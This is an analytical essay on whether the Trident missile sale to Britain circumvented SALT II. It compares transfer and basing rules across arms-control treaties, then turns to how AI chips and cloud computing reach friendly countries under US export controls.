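Even if the treaty allowed the sale, Carter feared how Soviet leaders, American senators and other NATO governments would react, so he put off agreeing to it from 1979 until 1980.

In preliminary talks in August 1979, Carter's deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, told the British that the administration had not decided whether to transfer the multiple-warhead technology. SALT II then seemed likely to pass the Senate by a narrow margin. According to *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order*, Soviet leaders would probably have argued in public that the sale violated the spirit of the non-circumvention clause, despite the American interpretive statement. Such a dispute could have turned wavering senators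 against the treaty and strengthened the Soviet case for counting British weapons in SALT III, the next round of talks, in which Carter hoped for much deeper cuts.

The Senate's mood worsened at the end of August, when American intelligence agencies reported a Soviet brigade in Cuba. The unit had been there since before the missile crisis of 1962, but the uproar delayed the debate on the treaty.

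NATO politics added a second reason to wait. In December the alliance was due to decide whether to station new American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe while offering Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The Danish, Dutch, Belgian and Norwegian governments were hesitant, and American officials worried that news of British missiles would give them an excuse to stay out. In October, Brzezinski, Brown and Vance advised Carter to tell Thatcher that he would agree, but to ask her to delay her formal request until after the NATO decision and the ratification of SALT II. They feared that an earlier deal would give the Soviets a "further incentive to scuttle SALT".

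By November, ratification seemed to depend on amendments that Moscow would dislike. Aaron told the British negotiator, Robert Wade-Gery, that the Russians might respond by demanding in return that Washington abandon the British deal, and that Carter could not survive losing the treaty that way. When Thatcher pressed Carter in person on 17 December, he would not agree, but he told her that nothing would prevent him from agreeing if the treaty failed in Congress.

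The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a week later ended the Senate's work on SALT II. Carter still hesitated, because critics at home and in Europe were accusing him of overreacting to the invasion and a Trident deal would have looked like a further overreaction. Brzezinski wanted to wait until 1981. Vance and Brown argued that an anxious British government might leak the story, which would do more damage than the sale. Carter sided with them on 17 March 1980.

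The treaty therefore restrained the sale for some months, but only because Carter wanted it ratified. Once he had little hope of that, it no longer restrained the sale. Doyle argues that the restraint would have been much stronger if Moscow had accepted the deep cuts that Vance proposed in March 1977. Carter could hardly have scrapped hundreds of American launchers while supplying Britain with an advanced new missile, and the Soviet leaders might have withdrawn from the treaty if he had.

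### The terms of 1980 and 1982

Carter and Thatcher (1980) agreed to the sale in principle in two short letters, *Sale of Trident I Missiles to the United Kingdom*. On 10 July, Thatcher asked for enough missiles to equip four British submarines, or five if Britain preferred, along with equipment and continuing support. The missiles would come with the devices that send warheads to separate targets, but Britain would make the warheads itself. Like Polaris, the force would be assigned to NATO unless the British government decided that supreme national interests were at stake. Carter agreed on 14 July, subject to American law.

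Neither letter mentioned SALT II. Thatcher wrote only that, as she understood it, the cooperation would be consistent with "the present and prospective international obligations of both parties". The word "prospective" presumably covered the unratified treaty. Carter did not address this in his reply. The White House's *Sale of Trident I Missiles to the United Kingdom* (1980) publicly presented the deal as the continuation of a nuclear partnership that had begun under President Franklin Roosevelt. This was consistent with the assurance that SALT II would not affect existing cooperation.

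Britain and the United States bargained hard over the price. Doyle's *The United States Sale of Trident to Britain* describes how American rules required the buyer to pay a proportionate share of development costs, about $400 million, unless the president reduced it. Britain got the 5 per cent surcharge used for Polaris, which would come to about $100 million. In return it agreed to provide crews for Rapier anti-aircraft missiles guarding American air bases in Britain, accepted plans to expand the American base on Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, and gave a weakened promise to spend more on conventional forces. Francis Pym, the defence secretary, told the Commons on 15 July that the whole programme would cost up to £5 billion over 15 years, with at least 70 per cent of it spent in Britain (Hansard (1980)).

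Britain never took delivery under this first deal, because in 1981 the Reagan administration decided to replace Trident I earlier than planned with a larger missile, Trident II (also called D-5). Had Britain kept the older missile, it would eventually have had to maintain it alone. In letters dated 11 March 1982, Reagan and Thatcher (1982) agreed to substitute the new missile, and Thatcher repeated her sentence about international obligations almost word for word. The defence secretary, Weinberger (1982), fixed Britain's contribution to development at $116 million in 1982 dollars, waived further charges in return for the Rapier crews, and let British firms compete for subcontracts.

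In October the two governments formalized the purchase. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1983) records that references to Polaris in the 1963 agreement would also mean Trident II. Formally, the sale therefore extended an agreement 16 years older than SALT II.

That description understated the change. *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order* calls the D-5 a completely new missile and notes that it could carry up to 14 warheads, the most that SALT II allowed on any submarine missile. But Reagan quickly agreed to the switch, because he put little weight on arms control at the time and worried far less than Carter about the Soviet response.

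### Sixty-four uncounted launchers

In an agreed statement attached to SALT II, the two sides listed the missiles they accepted as multiple-warhead types. The American missiles listed in the text published by the American Presidency Project are Minuteman III, Poseidon C-3 and Trident C-4. Any American submarine tube holding a Trident C-4 therefore counted towards both the overall limit of 2,250 and the limit of 1,200 on multiple-warhead missiles.

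Britain planned to put 16 tubes in each submarine, as it had with Polaris, so four submarines would carry 64. If those tubes had been American, they would have taken up about 2.8 per cent of the overall ceiling (64 / 2,250) and about 5.3 per cent of the multiple-warhead ceiling (64 / 1,200). Because they were British, none counted against the United States. The table adds the same calculation for the old Polaris force and the five-boat option.

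| British force | Launchers | Share of 2,250 | Share of 1,200 | Maximum warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, four submarines | 64 | 2.8% | None, as Polaris was not a listed type | 192 |
| Trident I, four submarines | 64 | 2.8% | 5.3% | 512 |
| Trident I, five submarines | 80 | 3.6% | 6.7% | 640 |

The warhead figures for the first two rows come from TIME's *Thatcher buys American*, and the last assumes the same eight warheads per missile. The choice of unit matters because a four-boat Trident force kept Britain at 64 launchers but increased its warheads by a factor of about 2.7. The 64 launchers would also have fitted within the 144 that Moscow was ready to allow America's allies in 1972. The more important change for the treaty was that Britain went from having no launchers of the kind covered by the 1,200 ceiling to having 64.

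The Ministry of Defence made a more favourable comparison, calculating that even five submarines would represent about the same proportion of Soviet delivery systems in the mid-1990s as Polaris had in 1970, and a rather lower proportion of Soviet warheads. The warhead claim required the Soviet total to grow more than threefold, since Britain's would rise from 192 to 640. The comparison supports the claim that Britain was only keeping pace, but it does not address whether the sale added to the forces that the ceilings were meant to fix, because those ceilings balanced American forces against Soviet ones.

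Britain's 64 launchers were a small share of a ceiling of 1,200. The American proposal of March 1977 would have allowed only 550 to 650 launchers for multiple-warhead submarine missiles, and the British force would have equalled 10 to 12 per cent of that. A few dozen launchers could also matter a good deal to a country already at its limit. To stay within the SALT limits in 1985, Reagan gave up the *Sam Rayburn* and its 16 tubes, a quarter of the number Britain was preparing to deploy.

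### What Moscow said

The British government did not formally notify the Soviet Union of the purchase. When asked about this in March 1985, the Foreign Office minister Richard Luce pointed to Pym's announcement in Parliament and the published memoranda (Hansard (1985)).

Soviet commentators objected to the missiles. *Soviet Perspectives on British Security Policy* (Clark and Lacy, 1986) collects translations from Soviet books and journals, several of which discuss Trident. V. Roshchupkin called the idea of leaving British and French missiles out of the European balance "demagoguery, pure and simple", because the weapons existed and were aimed at the Soviet Union. G. V. Kolosov described Trident as part of a build-up of British strategic forces and thought that nuclear cooperation had made Britain dependent on changes in American strategy. These writers wanted the British force included in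 the count. The Soviet Union had taken this position in 1972, and its officials revived it in the autumn of 1979, arguing that Soviet medium-range missiles were a counterweight to British and French ones. The British government disagreed, and maintained in 1980 that its submarines lay outside the talks on land-based missiles that NATO had offered.

No formal Soviet charge that the Trident sale breached Article XII has come to light. Moscow could have complained without leaving a public record, because the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides took such matters, met in private. But Moscow did publicly accuse the United States of gradually "crawling" out of SALT II, in a 1985 statement through the news agency Tass, after Reagan had made American compliance conditional on Soviet restraint (reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*). By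 1986, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow unsurprised by US shift on SALT II*, each side claimed to be observing the treaty and accused the other of violating it.

Moscow had plausible reasons to keep Article XII out of the argument over Trident. A formal complaint would have drawn the reply that Gilmour gave Churchill, and it would have rested awkwardly on a clause that was not legally in force. Soviet leaders also had more to gain from citing the new British missiles as a reason to count British forces in the next agreement.

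### Whether the sale circumvented the treaty

The argument that the sale was lawful starts with the text of the treaty, which neither limits British forces nor bans Trident. The British memorandum accordingly called the cooperation "fully consistent with the terms of the SALT II Treaty". Brown had already told senators that the interpretive statement allowed the United States to provide allies with modernised forces, including weapons like Trident.

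British control over the missiles strengthens the case that they were not American launchers in disguise. Pym told the Commons that the system would be "entirely in our ownership and operational control", and that even when assigned to NATO it could never be used without the direct authority of the British government. The main reason the government gave for having the force was that Soviet leaders might one day believe the United States would hold back from a nuclear war over Europe. Britain could still strike in that case, and it would be odd to describe missiles bought for that purpose as American.

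The claim about ownership is open to question. Doyle and Burr both describe the Trident II missiles as leased, and Doyle adds that Britain does not own any individual missile. But Thatcher asked in her letters to "purchase" them, and both governments called the deal a sale. This matters less under SALT II than it might seem, because the treaty counted launchers, and the launch tubes were in submarines that Britain built and owned.

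Britain's dependence on American support is a more serious difficulty. The United States produces and services the missiles and supplies the software for targeting and firing them. *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order* concludes that supplying the missiles gave Washington "a degree of control over Britain's nuclear policy". That control was limited, because the United States could presumably weaken the British force over time by withholding service but could not order a launch.

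The sale arguably defeated the purpose of the ceilings. Soviet leaders had accepted a limit on their own multiple-warhead launchers in exchange for the same limit on American ones, and the sale then gave the Western side 64 more launchers of a type the ceilings counted. The missiles would be targeted under NATO plans unless Britain decided that its supreme national interests were at stake. Neither Western government claimed that the sale was neutral in its effect. Carter told Thatcher that strengthening NATO's nuclear forces was among the highest priorities for Western security. But when the question was legal, both governments described the missiles as merely continuing an old arrangement.

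Reversing the parties tests the argument. If the Soviet Union had reached its ceiling and then sold Cuba enough of its own multiple-warhead missiles to arm several submarines, the United States would almost certainly have called it circumvention. A brigade of Soviet troops in Cuba was enough to stall SALT II in the Senate. The United States would answer that Cuba had no nuclear force to modernise, whereas Britain had kept 64 launchers at sea for a decade before the treaty. This is a real difference, but relying on it makes the legality of the sale depend on what allies already had when the ceilings were agreed. That favours the side whose allies armed first, and Moscow had no ally in Britain's position.

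The United States and Britain had the better case on the wording. The argument from the treaty's purpose shows at most that the sale weakened the treaty, and Article XII, unlike the Soviet draft of 1975, does not forbid weakening it.

SALT II never entered into force, so Article XII did not bind the United States when Carter signed his letter in July 1980. A Soviet complaint would have had to rely on the looser duty of a signatory or on Carter's promise to comply with the treaty.

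Even if the treaty had been ratified, its ceilings would have expired long before the British submarines were due in the early 1990s. A submarine's launchers counted only once it began sea trials, so the sale could have circumvented the ceilings only if a later agreement had extended them. Britain now has four Vanguard-class submarines, each able to carry 16 Trident II missiles, for a total of 64 launchers, as Thatcher's government planned in 1980.

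## Transfer and basing rules in other arms treaties

The dispute over Trident arose because Article XII of SALT II did not name the acts it forbade. Other arms treaties are usually more specific. Several ban the transfer of treaty-limited weapons to other states, and some also ban stationing them abroad. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe instead set its caps for each alliance as a whole, so members could transfer tanks to one another without evading the caps.

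### Bans without exemptions

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers. The United States and the British Empire could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The largest navies had to get rid of many ships, and friendly countries might have taken them. The United States had sold two battleships to Greece in 1914, and Britain had sold one to Chile in 1920. In Article XVIII, each power therefore promised not to dispose of a warship "by gift, sale or any mode of transfer" if it might then join a foreign navy.

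The article made no exception for allies. It covered every kind of warship, including destroyers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, and it applied even to sales among the five powers. Britain also could not have avoided scrapping a battleship by giving it to a dominion, because the whole empire shared one total. In April 1924 the Australian navy sank its flagship, the battlecruiser *Australia*, off Sydney to help meet the British limit.

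The treaty still allowed the export of new ships. Under Article XV, shipyards in the five countries could build warships for outsiders as long as the ships kept to the size and gun limits that bound the five powers themselves. Italian yards, for example, built two cruisers for Argentina. Article XVII addressed the risk that a builder might keep such ships, as Britain had in 1914 when it seized two battleships its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire. The article barred a power at war from taking over a warship under construction in its yards for another country.

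The 1972 ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In Article IX, each side promised "not to transfer to other States, and not to deploy outside its national territory" the systems or components that the treaty limited. An agreed statement extended the ban to technical descriptions and blueprints. Expecting the Soviet side to seek a similar rule for offensive arms, American negotiators declared in April 1972 that Article IX set no precedent because the transfer of offensive arms was "a far more complex issue". The Soviet side proposed such a rule in 1975.

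Article IX of the ABM Treaty was easier for the United States to accept because none of its allies had missile defences or was about to buy them. Britain and France even had reason to welcome the treaty, since their small nuclear forces would have had more trouble getting past a large Soviet defence.

The ban on deployment abroad later caused a dispute over radars. In the 1980s the United States replaced its old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a party's own territory and face outward. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule with a radar near Krasnoyarsk, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border, and the Soviet Union responded by citing Thule and Fylingdales. The United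 States argued that radars had stood at both sites before 1972 and that it was only modernising them, much as it described Trident as a continuation of Polaris. The U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Directive 313* instructed the American delegation to the treaty's 1988 review to reject any trade of Krasnoyarsk for the two radars on allied soil. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation.

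Article IX became a more serious constraint once the United States wanted missile defences in Europe. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 and in 2007 proposed stationing ten interceptors in Poland, which the article would have prohibited. It later cancelled that plan for other reasons.

### The exemption for existing cooperation

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, and New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, both ban the transfer of strategic arms. The United States had refused such a ban in the 1970s, but it could accept the later bans because both treaties exempt patterns of cooperation that existed when the parties signed.

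START I splits its rule on transfers between an article and an annexed statement. Article XVI, in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, forbids each party to take on international obligations that conflict with the treaty, as Article XIII of SALT II had done. In the first of the annexed statements, which are as binding as the articles, the parties agree not to transfer to third states any strategic offensive arms limited by the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*. Neither rule applies to "any patterns of cooperation, including obligations" on strategic arms that already existed between a party and a third state when the treaty was signed.

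The exemption does not mention Britain, but both sides acknowledged that the only existing pattern involving transfers was the American one with Britain, according to the American government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*. In a formal statement on 9 December 1989, the United States had said that it would sell Britain the Trident II system and continue to support it, and that it would store Britain's spare missiles at King's Bay, Georgia, and prepare them for use. American negotiators also insisted that Britain could test and deploy the missile with any number of warheads, and that none of this amounted to circumvention.

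According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, Soviet negotiators tried to limit the exemption first to the Trident II missile and then, when that failed, to submarine missiles in general. The United States refused both limits. It held that the pattern consisted of helping Britain maintain an independent nuclear force, and that Trident II was only the current example. On this reading, the exemption would also cover a successor missile that nobody had yet designed.

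Moscow got some safeguards. The United States had to notify it of transfers under the exemption, so Washington could not use British purchases to hide American missiles. In its formal statement on non-circumvention, the United States also endorsed Britain's intention to keep its force to a minimum. The commentary describes this endorsement as a concession to Soviet worries about unrestricted American help in modernising a force that START did not limit.

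START also banned testing a missile with more warheads than the treaty assigned to its type. The United States might have evaded this ban by labelling a test of its own missile British. In July 1990 the chief American negotiator clarified that the United States would treat any long-range missile launched from American soil as its own, and that launches from British submarines were a matter for Britain alone. His Soviet counterpart said the Soviet Union was satisfied. The assurances still left a gap, because American ranges could track British tests and American engineers could presumably learn from the results.

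The Soviet government also warned on the record that it might treat American help to Britain as a threat to its supreme interests, and withdraw, if that help both circumvented the treaty's terms and purposes and altered the strategic balance. Requiring both effects made this a demanding test, and any party could withdraw over its supreme interests anyway. But the statement gave Washington a rough idea of how far Moscow thought the exemption went.

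The two sides never agreed on what the SALT II clause meant for allies. In START they negotiated the American statement, and the Soviet Union formally took note of it. The legal position of Trident was therefore much clearer after 1991 than when Carter agreed to the first sale.

Of the two parties, only the United States benefited from the exemption. In a separate statement dated 31 July 1991, the Soviet Union declared that it had no patterns of cooperation involving transfers of strategic arms, which the United States took to mean that the Soviets could not start any. The ban still applied to American transfers to every ally except Britain. Under START, the United States could not have sold Trident missiles to Germany or Japan, even with conventional warheads.

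New START moved the transfer ban into the main text. Under Article XIII of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (U.S. Department of State, 2010), the parties "shall not transfer strategic offensive arms subject to this Treaty to third parties". Read literally, "third parties" is wider than START I's "third States" and could include a company. The exemption for existing patterns is nearly identical to START I's, and any ambiguity goes to a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

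The American commentary in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA* says the ban on conflicting obligations covers informal arrangements between governments as well as written agreements. It says the treaty does not define "pattern of cooperation", but that the phrase is broader than any existing sales agreement. Russia acknowledged the US pattern of cooperation with Britain as Washington had described it in 1991.

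Falling ceilings made this exemption more valuable. New START allowed each side 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not, so Britain's 64 tubes equalled 8 per cent of the limit, up from 2.8 per cent of the overall SALT II ceiling. Britain did not use all its tubes and had not enlarged its force, but that force was now larger relative to the number of launchers the treaty allowed the United States.

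### Bans on basing abroad

A state can also put weapons in an ally's territory without transferring them, as the United States did with its aircraft in Europe. In Article V of START I, each party undertook "not to base strategic offensive arms" outside its national territory if those arms were subject to the treaty's limits. New START repeats the rule in Article IV. The United States could have based bombers in Guam or Puerto Rico, which counted as its national territory, if it had declared the base.

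START I distinguished permanent bases from temporary stays abroad. Under an agreed statement, strategic arms had to be based at permanent sites that the treaty listed and that could support them over the long term. Submarines could still visit foreign ports, and aircraft could still fly abroad. Heavy bombers could also be stationed abroad temporarily, for example to fight a conventional war. If they stayed for more than 30 days, their owner had to notify the other party by the end of the thirtieth day. If it had more than 30 bombers abroad at once, it had to report this within 48 hours. The parties promised to discuss any doubts, but the treaty gave neither a right to inspect sites in third states.

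New START still allowed temporary stays and required notification, but did not repeat these thresholds in the article itself. Neither treaty needed to decide who controlled a bomber in an allied country, because the aircraft counted against its owner wherever it was and the ban dealt only with where it was based.

These rules gave Moscow part of what Brezhnev and Gromyko had wanted in the 1970s, when American missile submarines operated from Holy Loch in Scotland and Rota in Spain. But they came late. The United States had left Rota by 1979 and left Holy Loch in 1992, and Trident's longer range had already made such bases less necessary. The ban still did not cover the shorter-range American aircraft in Europe that Moscow had complained about, because START did not count them as strategic arms.

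### Where New START stands now

Both the transfer ban and the basing ban ended with New START on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but had promised to keep to the treaty's central numerical limits. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries observe those limits for another year. The treaty expired without an American reply, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Keeping to the limits informally would not in itself have revived the ban on transfers.

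The Bilateral Consultative Commission also ended, removing an established channel for dialogue, according to the American nuclear security organisation NTI. A party could have used the commission to ask whether a particular sale fell within the exemption. Without a treaty, Britain's Trident arrangement needs no exemption, and the rule that kept the United States from making a similar deal with another ally no longer applies.

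A replacement does not seem close. Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 without a breakthrough. Trump wants a modernised agreement that includes China, but China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). After the meeting, Trump said a deal would be hard to reach but he would keep working on it (The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026)). If the three do negotiate, the exemption may be harder to repeat, because China as well as Russia would have to accept a pattern of cooperation that only the United States has.

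Evasion through allies had stopped being a main concern well before New START lapsed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), the negotiators worried far less about blocking possible evasion schemes than about maintaining cooperation and openness. The simplified treaty still kept the transfer and basing rules, probably because they burdened neither side much by then.

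### When one state owns the missile and another controls the warhead

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains the broadest transfer ban. In Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer the weapons or control over them "to any recipient whatsoever". The ban does not cover missiles without warheads, so the United States could sell Trident missiles to Britain, which made its own warheads. This exclusion also allowed an arrangement in which a non-nuclear ally owned the missile and the United States kept the warhead.

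West Germany's air force owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, with a range of about 740 kilometres, while American soldiers kept custody of their nuclear warheads, so neither country could have used the weapon without the other. In 1987 these missiles became an obstacle to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their own ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

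The Soviet Union argued that a Pershing 1a with an American warhead was an American nuclear weapon. The United States answered that the missiles belonged to West Germany, which was not a party to the treaty, and that it would not bargain over an ally's forces. Each side based its argument on who owned one component, and the treaty had no rule for a weapon whose parts belonged to two states.

Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed the obstacle on 26 August 1987 by announcing that West Germany would dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. The treaty that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed that December did not list the German missiles, but a protocol covered their American warhead sections once a unilateral decision had released them from the existing programme of cooperation. Washington could therefore maintain that it had not negotiated over an ally's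 weapons, and Moscow still got rid of them. This probably would not have worked if Bonn had wanted to keep the missiles.

Russia has since used the argument about control to defend stationing shorter-range nuclear weapons in Belarus, which it began doing in 2023. Putin maintained that this did not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Russia kept control of the weapons, as the United States does with its nuclear bombs in Europe. New START's basing rule did not apply because it covered only strategic arms.

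### Caps on groups of states

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) instead set collective limits for allies. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. It divided them into two groups along alliance lines and let each group have up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. No single country could have more than 13,300 of those tanks.

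The members of each group then divided its total among themselves. NATO countries set national ceilings that added up to 19,142 tanks, including 4,166 for Germany, 4,006 for American forces in Europe, 2,795 for Turkey and 1,735 for Greece. A country could raise its ceiling only if another member of the same group lowered its own by at least as much. A tank counted toward the ceiling of the country that held it, so an American tank at a base in Germany counted toward the American ceiling, not the German one.

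These rules made transfers within an alliance fairly harmless to the other side. If Germany gave Greece 100 tanks while Greece was at its ceiling, Greece would have to destroy 100 older tanks to return to its limit. NATO would end up with 100 fewer tanks, just as if Germany had destroyed the 100 tanks itself.

NATO governments used this freedom on a large scale in the early 1990s, in a programme officials called cascading. The United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy passed on relatively modern equipment that they would otherwise have had to destroy, mainly to allies on the alliance's northern and southern edges. Greece and Turkey each received several hundred American M60 tanks, and Greece also received German Leopard 1s. Both countries were already slightly over their tank ceilings in 1990, so they had to scrap older American models to make room.

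The number of tanks therefore fell as the treaty required, but the quality of the remaining tanks improved. Greece and Turkey, which were rivals as well as allies, both ended up with better-armed forces. Moscow could not call the transfers circumvention, because the treaty limited numbers and did not ban transfers between allies. The donors also saved the cost of destroying the equipment.

The treaty was more vulnerable to movement out of the area it covered. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where they no longer counted. Western governments objected, although the treaty had not yet bound anyone when the equipment left. In June 1991 Moscow made a political commitment, outside the treaty, to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of the equipment, including 6,000 tanks.

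The group limits also depended on the groups lasting. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted in the eastern group, so Russia faced a larger alliance under an unchanged ceiling. A revised treaty that year would have replaced the group limits with national ceilings and added territorial ceilings on the ground equipment in each country, regardless of who owned it. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in 2007 and left it in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it as well.

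| Treaty | Forbidden act | Exemption | Effect on allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Passing any warship to a foreign navy (Article XVIII) | None, but yards could build new ships for outsiders within size limits | Friendly navies could not take surplus battleships |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Transferring nuclear weapons or control over them (Article I) | Does not cover missiles without warheads | Allies could own missiles for American warheads |
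| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Transferring missile defences or deploying them abroad (Article IX) | None | No limited American defences on allied soil until 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Keeping, making or flight-testing ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range | Did not bind allies | West Germany gave up its Pershing 1a missiles by its own decision |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | Exceeding group and national ceilings | Transfers within a group allowed under those ceilings | Greece, Turkey and others replaced old tanks with better ones |
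| START I, 1991 | Transferring strategic arms (First Agreed Statement) or basing them abroad (Article V) | Existing patterns of cooperation; port visits and temporary bomber stays | Britain could buy Trident II, but no other ally could |
| New START, 2010 | Transferring strategic arms (Article XIII) or basing them abroad (Article IV) | As in START I | As in START I, until the treaty expired in February 2026 |

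## How AI chips reach friendly countries and who uses them there

The arms treaties could usually assign each weapon to one country, because the state that held a missile or tank also decided how to use it. An AI chip's host, owner and user may be in three different countries, which is not unusual in cloud computing.

### Chips that never enter the sender's territory

American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips but do not make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, though it has begun to produce some in Arizona. Other firms then build the chips into servers, often elsewhere in Asia or in Mexico. A chip bound for a data centre in Malaysia may therefore never enter the United States, and American customs records would not show it leaving. Britain's Trident missiles, by contrast, came from American factories and an American depot in Georgia.

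The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, applies American export law to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended this authority to advanced chips bound for any country. The Trump administration later dropped most of the rule but kept the worldwide reach, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The US can therefore require a licence for a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia. This power depends on the American technology in the supply chain, so it would not cover a chip made without American tools or designs.

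### Six routes to a host country

The table lists the main ways chips reach a friendly country. The "sender" is the company or country that had the chips at its disposal before the move, wherever they were made. "Retained access" is the sender's ability to keep using them afterwards.

| Route | Owner of the chips | User | Retained access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's own data centre abroad | The sender | The sender and its customers | Full |
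| Sale to a foreign firm or state | The buyer | The buyer and its customers | None, unless the contract provides for it |
| Joint venture | One partner or a shared company | Whichever partners the contract names | Depends on the contract |
| Lease-back | A foreign buyer | The sender | Full for the term of the lease |
| Rental over the internet | A cloud operator | Customers in any permitted country | None, unless the sender is a customer |
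| Onward shipment of installed servers | A reseller, then the new recipient | The new recipient and its customers | Usually none |

A company that builds its own data centre abroad can run it from its home country much as it would one at home. The main difference is legal, since the host government can tax the site, inspect it, regulate its power supply or, in a crisis, seize it. BIS expected American developers to need such sites to find room for large clusters and to store models close to foreign customers. Chinese companies also build abroad. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that Alibaba, which runs a global cloud business, warned in November 2026 that new American rules could affect some of its overseas expansion plans.

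After an outright sale, the buyer decides what the chips compute, though the seller's government may still attach conditions. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, buyers in allied countries could receive chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside a list of trusted countries or rent those companies enough computing power to train the largest models. Such conditions restrict the buyer but do not let the seller use the chips. The buyer also depends less on the seller than Britain did with Trident, because installed chips can run for years without going back to the manufacturer, although the buyer may want software updates and spare parts.

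A joint venture contract can divide control in many ways. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) acknowledged that different parties may own a data centre, guard the building, own the chips, secure the network and have access to the computing power. Some large projects that American companies have planned with Gulf partners divide these roles among several companies. BIS required the owner of the chips to apply for approval, and any separate operator needed approval as well.

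In a lease-back, the sender sells chips to a foreign buyer and then rents their computing power. The buyer earns rent but bears the risk that the chips lose value. Most developers of the leading AI models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Because renting is so common, an outsider would find it hard to tell a lease-back from an ordinary cloud contract without knowing who arranged the original purchase.

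In an ordinary rental, the customer logs in from anywhere and runs its own software on the operator's machines, so it can train a new model or run one it already has. A customer that only sends questions to a model someone else operates has much less control, because it does not choose the model or how the chips run it. BIS made a similar distinction in 2025. Its conditions for approved companies required permission to train the largest models for customers from outside the trusted countries, but did not restrict renting out chips to run models or selling access to a finished model.

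An owner can ship installed servers to another country by truck or aircraft, and the recipient needs only a building with enough power and cooling. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Diverted hardware is clearly in demand. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026.

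### How much computing power is abroad

Published estimates measure where chips are, who owns them, or who uses them. An estimate of the chips a country's companies hold or rent abroad would have to combine all three.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the total performance of AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the total, up from 40 per cent in 2019. According to the study, a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

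Only about 10 per cent of the performance was outside the United States and China, which sets a rough upper limit on what American and Chinese companies together could have held or rented in third countries. If American companies had used all of it, they would have added about 13 per cent to the capacity located in the United States (10 / 75). A smaller part could matter much more to China, since renting a third of it would have added about 22 per cent to the capacity located there (3.3 / 15). The estimate dates from April 2025 and covers known supercomputers, not every chip, so the share abroad may be quite different now.

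Epoch AI separately estimates who owns AI chips and who uses them. *AI Chip Owners* converts different chips into a common unit, the Nvidia H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, based on the number of operations each chip performs. These estimates rely on company disclosures and outside analysts, and a significant minority of the chips goes to an "Other" category. *AI Chip Users* estimates how much computing power the leading developers use for research, training and serving customers, whoever owns the chips. A laboratory that rented all its chips would not appear among the owners but could be one of the largest users.

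Neither set of estimates directly shows how much of a company's computing power is in a foreign country. An exact figure would require cloud operators' contracts, which are mostly confidential.

### The American limit on chips abroad, 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to limiting the share of its companies' AI chips that can be located abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency. Its most trusted group of countries consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could apply for a general approval to build data centres in most of the world without needing a separate licence for each chip shipment.

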